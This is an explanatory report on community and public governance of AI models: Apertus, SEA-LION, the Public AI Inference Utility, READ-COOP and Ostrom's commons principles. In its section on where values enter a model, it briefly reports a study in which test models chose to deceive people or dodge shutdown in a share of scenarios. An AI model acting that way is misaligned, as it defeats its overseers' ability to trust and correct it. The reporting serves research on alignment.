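# Community-Governed AI Models and Whether Local Governance Changes Model Values

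## What it means for a community to govern an AI model

Community governance of an AI model means that people outside the developer's management have some say over the model, from a chance to comment on it to outright ownership. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then write new text. *Public AI*, a policy article on the OECD's AI site, notes that a small group of technology companies controls most of the leading models, along with the chips and cloud services behind them. Staff at these companies decide how the models should behave.

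Public bodies, cooperatives, Indigenous organisations and volunteers have built their own AI models. Swiss public institutions released a language model called Apertus in 2025. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds speech recognition for the Māori language, and a European cooperative runs Transkribus, which reads historical handwriting. Other efforts leave ownership unchanged and ask the public to help write the rules. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Among people who follow these efforts, some think ownership is what matters, some think asking the public is enough, and some expect neither to change a model's values much, meaning the priorities it shows when choosing between defensible answers.

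### Where values enter a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and values can enter at every one.

Governing a model begins with choosing its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters by training four fairly small models from scratch and varying only the material about AI systems. Each model was then given scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving people or dodging a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well, at roughly 1% of the training text, reduced that to 9%. The scenarios cover how an AI should act and don't cover questions such as what a family owes its grandparents, so applying the result to a community's values is an extrapolation. Still, a very small share of the text had a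 large effect, and at most companies the developer's own staff choose that text.

Training on all this text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Making one is expensive, so many local projects start from a base model that a large company has released. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score answers. Some started from Meta's Llama and some from Google's Gemma. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across all ten, the Llama group leaned towards words for individual achievement and the Gemma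 group towards words for relationships. The difference was of medium size, and the study traced it back to the base models. A community that uses a released base model can choose which one to start from, but has little say beyond that over the leanings it inherits.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate, which seem to matter more than intended. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama and Qwen models 550 contested questions at points during post-training, such as whether to stop immigration. One set of examples came from real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and it made a Llama model markedly more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of training. A synthetic set pushed the same model towards support. Both sets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not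 to shape their views on immigration. Google DeepMind found a related pattern in its Gemini models. Versions trained only through pretraining and example answers scored much like the finished products on safety tests. Its researchers do not extend the claim to other model families.

Next come preferences. Paid annotators, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that it scores well without straying too far from where it began. In the standard mathematical treatment, the adjusted model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

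p₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where p₀ is the probability before the adjustment, r is the reward model's score, and β sets how heavily the score counts. The old probability stays in the product. An answer that the model almost never gave before will therefore stay rare unless the reward favours it strongly, and ordinary preference data does not do that for values. Bhatia and colleagues found that widely used preference datasets barely moved a model's stances, because the two answers in a pair tend to differ in tone or length and agree on substance. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, one common training method shifted the model a good deal and another hardly at all. Anyone who wants to collect a community's preferences has to make sure the options on offer differ in their values to begin with.

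Developers can also write down what they want. A constitution, in this field, is a written list of principles for judging a model's answers during post-training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at Anthropic, using about ten principles to replace human judgements of harm. It runs as follows:

1. The developers take an assistant that has learned only to be helpful and send it harmful requests, say for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It often complies.
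2. They ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrite it, and they repeat this with principles drawn at random.
3. They train a model on the final rewrites, as example answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a language model acting as judge (an "LLM judge") picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.
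5. The developers adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Power over a community-governed model is shared between whoever writes its principles and the judge model that interprets them. If a community adds the principle "treat elders with respect", the judge decides which of two answers is more respectful, and that decision reflects whatever leanings the judge acquired in its own training. The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls the oversight of one model through another "alignment by proxy".

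Bai and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had picked their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the list and adapt it to the place where people would use the model. Public input processes have since tried what the footnote seems to suggest, but company staff still do most of the writing. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote the current document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which explains its reasons at length, whereas the earlier version listed separate rules. Anthropic sought comments on it from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible responses.

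The last stage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys a model places before each conversation. It is the easiest stage to change because it needs no training, and it is usually short. In *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. A prompt does not erase the effects of earlier training. Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training and the same prompt asking for good behaviour, but the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

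### How much power a community holds

A description of community governance needs to cover both the stage a community takes part in and what it can do there. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the usual measure of what it can do, a ladder of eight rungs that ranks participation by how far citizens determine the outcome. Arnstein had advised the United States government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many meetings that changed nothing. She did not count the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

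For AI models, Arnstein's ladder can be shortened to five positions: being informed, being consulted, advising, deciding and owning. Advising corresponds to placation, where citizens can give advice but officials keep the right to decide. Binding power, the right of a community body to settle a matter, begins one step higher, at deciding. Owning matches the top of the ladder only roughly, because Arnstein meant full managerial control, which legal ownership does not always bring. For example, a country's residents may own a national model through the state but have no power to change it.

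Arnstein saw some value in the lower rungs. Consultation worked in Denver, where planners wanted to teach residents to shop more wisely because local storekeepers overcharged. Residents replied that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Of Arnstein's criticisms, the one about surveys applies best to AI. Poor mothers kept telling surveyors that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suspected that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. People asked to rate a developer's list of principles are in much the same position.

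She was frank about the ladder's limits too. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are one bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs.

Researchers who apply the idea to AI tend to place current practice low. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations in the tokenistic middle, along with transparency reports that create no enforceable right of influence. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues use a related scale in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), which runs from "consulting" through "including" and "collaborating" to "owning". They rate ordinary preference collection as "consulting", since annotators mostly pick between two outputs to serve the development team's goals. They rate Collective Constitutional AI as partly "including", because participants could propose principles and vote on them, but they judge the stakes to be low, with no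 guarantee of how anyone's input would affect the model.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects with documented participation, counting projects that involved people at several stages once for each stage. People took part in framing the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. The proportions are rough because the catalogue covers AI of all kinds and includes only projects that English and German searches could find, but outsiders took part least often in the technical stages, which is where the training studies locate much of a model's values.

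### Four claims that people run together

Supporters of local governance tend to promise several things at once. A locally governed model may give people access to AI they could not otherwise use, inspect or afford. It may have more legitimacy, because the people it affects had a fair say in decisions about it. It may also be more accurate about the local language and customs, or have different values. Each of these can be true without the others, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

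*Public AI* distinguishes open access to a system's components from democratic control over it, and many models offer only open access. Anyone can download DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model, but doing so gives them no say in how the company trains the next one. Legitimacy depends on how a model's rules are adopted. If a fair assembly approved every word of a company's constitution after deliberation, the model would answer exactly as before, but its rules would be more legitimate to the people who live with them.

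Knowledge and values are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both "culture". *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) gives examples from Singapore and from international surveys. The location of the Merlion statue is a fact, the statement that Singaporeans value being on time is a description of values, and the question of whether men make better business executives than women asks the model to take a side. Only the last is about the model's own priorities. According to *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), values also guide and justify behaviour in a way that facts about a culture do not.

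On the imaginary island of Tamsey, the eldest child stays near ageing parents, and the family meets before anyone accepts work abroad. A nurse of 29, the eldest of three, asks a chatbot whether to take a hospital job overseas while her father recovers from a stroke. One model correctly describes the custom, including which uncle chairs the meeting, then advises her to put her career first, send money home and refuse to feel guilty. Another has the same facts, but its advice starts with who would look after her father, whether the hospital might hold the post for a year, and what the family could agree to. Both answers are defensible, and both models would get full marks in a quiz on Tamsey customs, but only the second answer reflects how most islanders would weigh the decision. A model might also give advice that matches the islanders' priorities while getting details of the custom wrong,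 such as which uncle chairs the meeting.

Real models show something like this gap between knowledge and behaviour. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, an Indonesian host receives a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. Given the country and two options, three models picked the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time. Asked for advice in their own words, they recommended it only 58% to 75% of the time. When no country was named, their advice fitted English-speaking countries far better than the rest. When the prompt stated a false custom, the share of fitting answers dropped to between 16% and 43%. Blocking that false statement inside the model mostly restored the right answer, so the model still had the knowledge but had not used it. The study measures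 customs such as gift etiquette more than priorities such as how to weigh duty against ambition, but it does mean that a high score on cultural knowledge is poor evidence of shared values.

### The main kinds of effort

Efforts at community governance differ mainly in who organises them. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) groups together many of those in which the communities that produce and depend on a shared resource also look after it. Data cooperatives are modelled on credit unions. In Indigenous data governance, a people claims collective control over its data, in addition to the rights of each individual. BigScience, a volunteer research collaboration, used a public grant of supercomputer time to train an openly licensed language model. A consultation run by a developer falls outside this group because the company keeps the resource and makes the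 final decision.

The table classifies one example of each kind by stage and power. Transkribus and Te Hiku Media's tools transcribe handwriting and speech and do not give advice, so they are more useful for studying how ownership works than whether it changes a model's values.

| Kind | Example | Stage it touches | Power held |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Apertus (Switzerland) | Choice of text through post-training | Owning, through public institutions and not residents directly |
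| Cooperative | Transkribus (Europe) | Training material and the running service | Owning, by members |
| Indigenous | Te Hiku Media (New Zealand) | Recordings, their licensing, and training | Owning, by a Māori organisation |
| Volunteer | BigScience (international) | Choice of text and base model | Deciding, by those who join |
| Developer-run consultation | Collective Constitutional AI (United States) | Constitution | Advising; the company decides |

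## The case for publicly and nationally owned models

Supporters of publicly owned AI point out that a developer's staff make most of the choices that shape a model. When those staff work for a company, the public has only as much say as the company allows, and the company can withdraw it. Supporters conclude that the public must own the institution that trains the model to have a guaranteed say.

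Schlag makes the case for national public models in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a slide deck from April 2026. He co-leads Apertus, a model that two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre. He considers relying on a few foreign providers a strategic risk because "whoever controls the development controls how the AI behaves" and whoever runs a model sees what its users type. He also thinks that current models cannot provide the transparency the EU's AI Act demands, that scientists need open data to reproduce results, and that students learn more from building a model than from using one. He mentions local values only as one of several things, along with language coverage and legal compliance, that Swiss researchers want the freedom to work on.

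Tice and colleagues' experiment with training text partly supports the claim about control. But developers don't always get the behaviour they intend, as the accidental shifts on immigration in Bhatia and colleagues' study showed. A public that owns a model's development can look for such accidents and correct them, which is a benefit, but it can't be sure the model will end up with the public's values.

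### Why open weights are not enough

Many companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a community still has reason to pay for an institution when it can get a capable model for free, because weights alone are of little use to most people. Several of the researchers work for public AI organisations, so they are arguing for something they also build.

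Tan and colleagues base their argument on a difference between large models and most open-source software. Anyone with an ordinary computer can use, change and pass on an open-source program, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and running it for the public keeps costing money. Post-training also improves with records of what users asked and how they reacted, and the company that runs the service keeps those records. They compare the result to a library whose books are free but whose collection is so large that nobody can find one without hiring a private guide.

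Access can also end, since Meta can revoke the licence for its Llama models and has no obligation to publish the next version. Another of their points probably matters more to a community that cares about values. Developers make many of the decisions that affect safety during pretraining and data selection, so they have settled much of the model's behaviour before they release the weights. The inherited leanings that Christian and colleagues found fit this well.

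Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for post-training, data and deployment as well as pretraining. They want researchers and local communities to be able to adapt competitive models, and private firms to commit to openness and community control. They also want institutions "accountable to the public", such as governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, to host and maintain the models.

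That list is generous, because voters can remove a government but can do little about a university's language model and less about a nonprofit's. The argument establishes that someone has to pay for and run the later stages if open models are to be useful, but not that it has to be a state, or how a resident would hold the institution to account.

The OECD-site article *Public AI* sets a higher standard, requiring public control (collective decision-making and accountability) as well as open components and a public purpose. It defines six levels of publicness, from commercial provision with some public features to full public infrastructure. According to the article, most public projects will keep depending on commercial chips and cloud services but can be much more independent in their data and models.

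### National models in late 2026

A government that wants its own model has several options, which give it different amounts of control. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set them out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, drawing on their work on Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. The quickest is to pay a company for each request, which leaves almost all control with the supplier. A private copy of a commercial model costs more to set up but does not change without warning. A government can also license a company's base model, or download an open one, and do the post-training itself. Training from scratch is the most expensive option and the only one that lets a government control every part of the process, including the model's values.

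Lu and colleagues use "government" to include ministries, state-backed institutes, and even private firms over which the state has enough leverage. They use "building" to mean strategic control, whatever the builder's legal form. This definition makes sense for an official who has to approve a purchase. It also allows a private company to produce a country's sovereign model, and it leaves out residents.

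SEA-LION has moved far down this scale. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first versions from scratch on permissively licensed text. Most later versions start from companies' models. In late 2025 the programme switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The partners added 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Southeast Asian text to the 36 trillion on which Alibaba had trained the model, an increase of about 0.3%.

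The May 2026 release depends even more on Alibaba. According to AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate a much larger one, a technique called distillation, using AI Singapore's own set of Southeast Asian instructions. AI Singapore also warns that it has not aligned the model for safety and tells developers to do so themselves. SEA-LION's behaviour therefore depends first on Alibaba's choices, then on AI Singapore's instructions, and then on whatever the deploying organisation adds. Schlag's slides still list SEA-LION among the models whose makers "share everything". That was closer to true of the early versions, but Alibaba does not disclose its training data.

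The project still has a purpose. Sanders and Schneier see a hard choice between cost and usefulness. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a government minister, said openly that SEA-LION was not competing on the global leaderboards. He wanted teams that understand the region, and gave the example of healthcare tools for Indonesia, which have to allow for the different ways families there make decisions, a matter of values as well as language. But the public participation he described was a contest in which more than 200 teams registered to build applications with the model, and he mentioned no role for them in governing it.

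| Model | Builder | Main funding | Starting point | Who decides how it behaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre | Swiss public funds | From scratch | The research team |
| SEA-LION v4.5 (Singapore) | AI Singapore | National Research Foundation | Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma | The original company, then AI Singapore, then whoever deploys it |
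| ALIA (Spain) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spanish public funds | From scratch | The project team |
| EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM (Europe) | Research consortia | EU funds and public computing grants | From scratch | The project partners |
| Humain's Arabic model (Saudi Arabia) | MiniMax, a Chinese company, for Humain | Saudi Public Investment Fund, through Humain | MiniMax's technology | The two companies |

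In every row, a research body or a company decides, and citizens have no vote. Apertus comes closest to an exception, because its team surveyed about 140 Swiss residents on the charter it had written and plans to set up a broader democratic process later.

The European projects are also becoming less national. Tan and colleagues list six earlier models for languages such as Finnish, Swedish and Italian, most of which used public computing grants. These models worked for their languages, but they split public resources so thinly that none had enough computing to be a leading model. Money and effort are now moving to broadly multilingual projects such as EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, an opinion article by Taylor and Tan, urges middle-sized countries to go further and pool their energy, computing, data and talent. Pooling may be the only way to build a competitive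 model, but it weakens the original argument, because each public's claim on a model shrinks as more countries share it.

In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO leads GPT-NL, and Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites GPT-NL and Apertus as local initiatives that support its principles, mainly that people affected by a technology should control it. But it credits the two models only with transparency, respect for legal safeguards and the inclusion of under-represented cultures. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, but it is a private body that gets computing power from Google and NVIDIA.

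Elsewhere "sovereign" often means a domestic company. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Indosat, a telecoms firm, is building Indonesia's Sahabat AI and that South Korean companies are competing in a government-sponsored contest for the best homegrown model. Gordon also finds that people use the word to mean protecting personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and a secure supply in smaller economies. Gordon does not list giving residents a say among these aims. A board of European nationals oversees France and Germany's partnership with the companies Mistral and SAP for public administration, but nationality alone does not make the board members anyone's representatives.

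Companies have responded to the demand by selling clouds and language models to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls this *sovereignty-as-a-service* and cites a warning that such products can disguise a continuing dependence on the United States.

*Thomson* (2026) describes one developer's method for building sovereign models, which trains them on the constitution of an open project that invites public contribution and debate. The method avoids commercial constitutions on the grounds that they are proprietary and can change. The open constitution's licence also lets anyone modify it, so a government could adopt the public's text and then rewrite the parts it disliked.

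### The Public AI Inference Utility

Research centres can train and publish a model, but few can run a public service. The Public AI Inference Utility was created to fill that gap (inference means running a trained model). Public AI, a nonprofit project unrelated to the OECD-site article that shares its name, launched the utility in September 2025, on the day Apertus was released. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electricity utility.

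When a user on Public AI's website or a developer's program sends a question, the system runs the chosen model on one of several computing clusters and returns the answer. Basic use is free because national computing centres in Switzerland and Australia, Amazon's cloud business AWS and smaller cloud firms have donated capacity. Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund the team, according to Public AI's *About us*. By July 2026 Public AI was serving a new version of Apertus, and its system also helped to host EuroLLM and ALIA.

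Use has grown from a small base. *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), from a volunteers' meeting about the Swiss side of the service, gives a figure of 1,534 active users, with a warning that it is unreliable. One participant said most people she had talked to had never heard of Public AI. In June 2026, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues wrote in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that there were thousands of users a day. They work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, and the article promotes the arrangement.

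The Utility does let anyone use models that would otherwise need expensive hardware, and users can choose to add a conversation to an open dataset. The dataset would partly address the problem that Tan and colleagues raise, by giving public developers some of the records that companies keep to themselves. Switzerland and Singapore also have national system prompts. Public AI invites users to "decide as a community" what these should contain, but does not explain how a community would do that. Tice and colleagues' experiment also suggested that a system prompt is a weak way to give a model values.

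Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* (2025) names Metagov, an American nonprofit, as the service's legal operator. Metagov may change or end the service at any time and close any account for any reason, and it does not control what the model providers do with users' prompts. The terms, from September 2025, offered no localised data storage outside the United States, whereas Jourdan and colleagues describe a system in Zurich that kept user data within Swiss jurisdiction. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the arrangement changed or covers only part of the service.

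Amazon's filtering software also checks each request to Apertus on that system and blocks prohibited topics. Amazon's customers can normally configure such filters, so Amazon may not be choosing the topics. Even so, the answers a Swiss resident gets from a publicly owned model depend partly on settings that neither the model's owners nor the resident controls.

Public AI says that "public governance" means its funding, choice of models and operating principles are open. On the scale adapted from Arnstein's ladder, this counts as being informed, the lowest position. Donors provide the computing for free and can withdraw it, and Public AI plans to rely more on state and institutional contributions, advertising and paid subscriptions. It is better described as a public-interest service than as a public utility, at least until a public body has a duty to keep it running.

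### State ownership and community governance

The argument for ownership contains two claims, that control of development is necessary for a guaranteed say and that public ownership provides it.

Chau (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, disputes the first, arguing that what matters is who controls a model's behaviour in use. In Chau's view, a country that writes the rules for its AI systems, tests whether they follow them, and can replace one model with another keeps its sovereignty even if all the models are foreign. SEA-LION has some of this flexibility because it has versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*.

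This is persuasive for tasks with rules that an official can check, such as whether a benefits assistant quotes the right regulation, but less so for values. Instructions are the cheapest option Chau recommends, and they have the same weakness as national system prompts. Replacing a model helps only if a suitable alternative exists, and the available models may share the leaning that a community wants to escape. A guaranteed say over values probably does require control of at least some of the training. That needn't mean building a national model from scratch, and a community could gain a lot from owning only the post-training.

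The second claim is harder to defend, and the clearest evidence against it comes from Apertus, the strongest example. Swiss civil servants lead the project and public money pays for it, but Sanders and Schneier, who support public AI, report that it is largely independent of Switzerland's political institutions by design. Its scientists did not want to be obliged to take political input or give up decisions about their own project. Citizens therefore have less oversight of Apertus than they might expect to have over a public water or electricity agency.

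University researchers who don't answer to ministers are a safeguard against political control of a national model. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* traces the push for sovereign models in South Korea and Taiwan to the way foreign chatbots answered politically charged questions, and describes Korean efforts to build models that reflect "national historical truths". Citizens of one country can disagree bitterly about its history, and a minister who controlled the national model could make it give the government's version. But the researchers' independence also keeps residents out of decisions about the model. Public broadcasters and courts combine independence with legal mandates, appointment rules and ways to complain or appeal, and a national model could have something similar.

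On the imaginary island of Tamsey, state ownership would not guarantee good advice for the nurse whose father has had a stroke. If the island's government trained the chatbot, the advice would reflect the judgement of whoever ran the ministry's AI office. They might know the island well and get the advice right, but if they got it wrong, her family would have no more power to change it than if it came from an American company.

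National ownership also leaves open which communities' values a model should reflect. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), which finds that people use "AI sovereignty" for projects with quite different purposes, says that national data collections can exclude minority knowledge. In India, a single official set of values would be foreign to a great many people, and *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper with the same main title as Chau's essay, argues that any Indian version has to recognise the country's federal character and social pluralism.

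*The urban right to AI* distinguishes most sharply between government control and community authority. In its four-tier model, government control can improve accountability, but experts tend to stay in charge and participation is mostly consultation. Communities hold formal authority only in a separate tier, through arrangements such as citizen assemblies with oversight powers, cooperatively owned datasets and enforceable audit rights. A state could grant all of these over a model it owns, and could impose some of them on a private company by law. Community authority is therefore distinct from state ownership, though ownership makes it easier to arrange.

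A Danish proposal tries to supply what ownership leaves out. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that a national programme has a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot claim, and then ask who would write its rules. They suggest a constitution that citizens and a deliberative body revise in repeated rounds. Each provision would carry one of these labels:

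- *Settled*, if deliberation produces agreement. Human rights commitments have this status from the start.
- *Contested*, if an informed disagreement about values persists between social groups. The document then prints the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing.
- *Underdetermined*, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter to those who interpret or deploy the model.

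Recording the losing side lets people notice if the same group loses every time. The record does not determine what the model will say on contested points, because Beltoft and colleagues leave that to training and deployment. The model might present several views, follow the majority's wording by default, or pass the question to a person. Whoever chooses among these behaviours holds a good part of the power that the constitution was meant to share out.

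Beltoft and colleagues have so far tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned members held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. Real governments cannot assume that proportion. Beltoft and colleagues also acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes choices about values that may lack democratic authority.

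## The case for cooperatives and community-owned data

Swiss public money paid for Apertus, yet Swiss residents have no vote on how it behaves. Supporters of community ownership think a state is too distant to represent the people who use a system. They want ownership to go to those who supply the data and are affected by the results, such as the archivists whose corrections train a handwriting model or the speakers whose recordings train a speech recogniser.

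Garrido-Merchán gives the fullest theory of this position. He argues that communities can hold data, models and computers in common, under rules they make themselves, whereas most writing on AI governance assumes that either companies own these things or a state sets rules for them. His case against relying on the state draws on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that central plans fail when they override practical local knowledge. For example, a ministry might record a minority language competently without knowing that some of the songs are only for funerals.

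Evidence that communities can manage shared resources comes from pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. Most of the shared ones belong to a limited group that makes its own rules, and some have lasted for centuries. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, identified eight principles that the lasting ones tend to follow. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that a shared pasture ends in ruin because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage to the grass, but Ostrom showed that he had described land with no rules.

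### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to judge AI projects. For a community that owns speech recordings, trains a model on them and needs computers to do it, they work out roughly as follows:

1. The community settles what it shares and who may use it. For recordings, this means a catalogue and a list of members. The boundary holds while the community controls access, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass them on.
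2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take bears some relation to what they put in. An archive that supplies corrected transcripts might pay less to use the model. The danger is free-riding, since a rich company can use an open dataset as much as it likes and pay nothing towards its upkeep.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle does most to separate a commons from a company or a regulator. Public supercomputing programmes tend to fall short of it, because administrators decide who gets time on the machines. A model can also affect people outside the community, who have no vote.
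4. Those who monitor the resource answer to its users. Computing is easy to meter. A dataset needs records of where each item came from and what the speaker agreed to. With downloaded weights, nobody can see what a stranger does on a private machine.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence. AI projects have few penalties short of expulsion. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals train one model together without pooling their patients' records, and each sends in only the changes that its own records make to the model. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, all the others can do is exclude it.
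6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. If a speaker wants to withdraw a recording, the community can delete it from the dataset. Removing its influence from a model is much harder and may mean training the model again.
7. Governments respect the community's right to organise. For AI, this mostly means laws that recognise cooperatives, trusts and licences. A group that holds its data by custom may lack a legal form that a foreign court would accept.
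8. Large systems consist of smaller ones that run their own affairs. The EU's shared supercomputers come close, with national centres inside a joint European body. A village archive could likewise keep control of its recordings and join a larger body to get computing.

Several of the difficulties in this list arise because Ostrom studied resources that get used up. Computing is such a resource, since an hour on a chip that one group uses is unavailable to everyone else, but a million people can copy a model's weights without using them up. Garrido-Merchán, following Ostrom's own later work on knowledge, answers that the labour of checking, documenting, hosting and legally defending a dataset is limited even if its contents are not.

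That is true, but it changes the problem. Herders need rules to stop one another from taking too much, whereas a language community that publishes its model needs money for upkeep and has already lost most of its say over how others use the model. Ostrom's principles best fit computing, the resource that communities are least likely to own.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that an AI commons will last only if it combines several resources, because a data cooperative without computers depends on whoever has them. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin. He rates how developed each kind of project is from his own reading of the literature, and he calls the result a map, not a measurement. The projects are also young, whereas Ostrom could compare irrigation systems that had lasted for many generations.

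### READ-COOP

READ-COOP, the cooperative that runs Transkribus, is the best-documented AI cooperative, but most of the documentation comes from insiders. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, most of whom work for READ-COOP or sit on its board, tell its history in *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (2025). Independent research is scarce. In a chapter on the same case, *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos see a lot of potential in cooperatives but note that there is little research on cooperatives and AI.

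Transkribus users correct the service's mistakes, and with their consent, the corrections help train better models for everyone on the platform. Universities developed Transkribus with €10.6 million of EU research funding, which ran out in 2019. To keep the service running, they founded a European Cooperative Society, a type of company that people and institutions from several EU countries can own together.

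Terras's *Cooperative AI in the Archive* reports that READ-COOP had 261 members in 36 countries and more than 400,000 registered users by October 2025. A member can be a whole library, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Even so, most of the people whose corrections may improve the models have no vote, though they can pay to become members.

A share in READ-COOP costs €250. An individual member gets one vote, however many shares they buy. An institution needs four shares for its first vote and can have at most five votes, which requires 20 shares. The European Commission's *European Cooperative Society* describes the usual principle for this kind of company as one member, one vote, with some weighting allowed for the amount of business a member does. At READ-COOP, an archive that spends €5,000 on shares has five times as many votes as a historian who spends €250, although the cap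 stops any single institution from buying control. In October 2024, individuals made up 45% of the members and held 10% of the shares.

READ-COOP's general meeting of members has the final say, as the cooperative announced when it was founded. Members vote on the statutes, policies and finances, while a board of two to five directors, at least two of them employees, runs the business. The *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022) also let a member whom the board has expelled appeal to the general meeting, the kind of low-cost way to settle disputes that Ostrom had in mind.

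The decisions on record are mostly routine. A unanimous vote in 2021, recorded in the statutes, corrected the misspelt name of a founding member. On bigger matters, such as new prices and the move from a desktop program to a website, managers told members their plans, collected their views and say they took them seriously. Members have also tried out mock-ups of new features and commented on the logo. Most of this counts as consultation on the scale adapted from Arnstein's ladder. But members can also make binding decisions at a general meeting, which a company's customers can't.

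READ-COOP's members take part in governance more than members of most cooperatives do. Terras and colleagues cite research on British consumer cooperatives in which at least 95% of members took no part in governance. At READ-COOP's 2025 annual meeting, 29% of members attended or sent a proxy, down from 62% in 2020, although the number taking part rose from 34 to 75.

Membership fees don't cover READ-COOP's costs, so it also sells subscriptions and page-processing credits, takes on large transcription contracts and wins the occasional grant. It puts any profit back into the service. In October 2024 it employed 36 people, many of them part-time. Terras and colleagues say that every co-owner would have to agree before another business could buy it. This protects members from a sale they don't want, but in a financial crisis the cooperative would have no investor to turn to and would have to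 ask its members for more money.

Users can export their documents and transcripts but not the models they have trained. READ-COOP does not publish the model weights because it fears that large AI companies would use them to offer a rival service. Ostrom's first principle, that a commons needs clear boundaries, supports this policy, since a cooperative that gives away its main asset can no longer control who uses it. The policy is harder to reconcile with the idea that those who supply the data should own the resulting models. In a 2023 survey, one member complained that Transkribus is expensive "and you don't own the model data".

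The same survey offers some evidence on why people join, though only 34 members replied, most of them early supporters. Seven gave the members' discount as a reason, seven said they wanted to support the service's development, and three wanted to influence its direction.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori data

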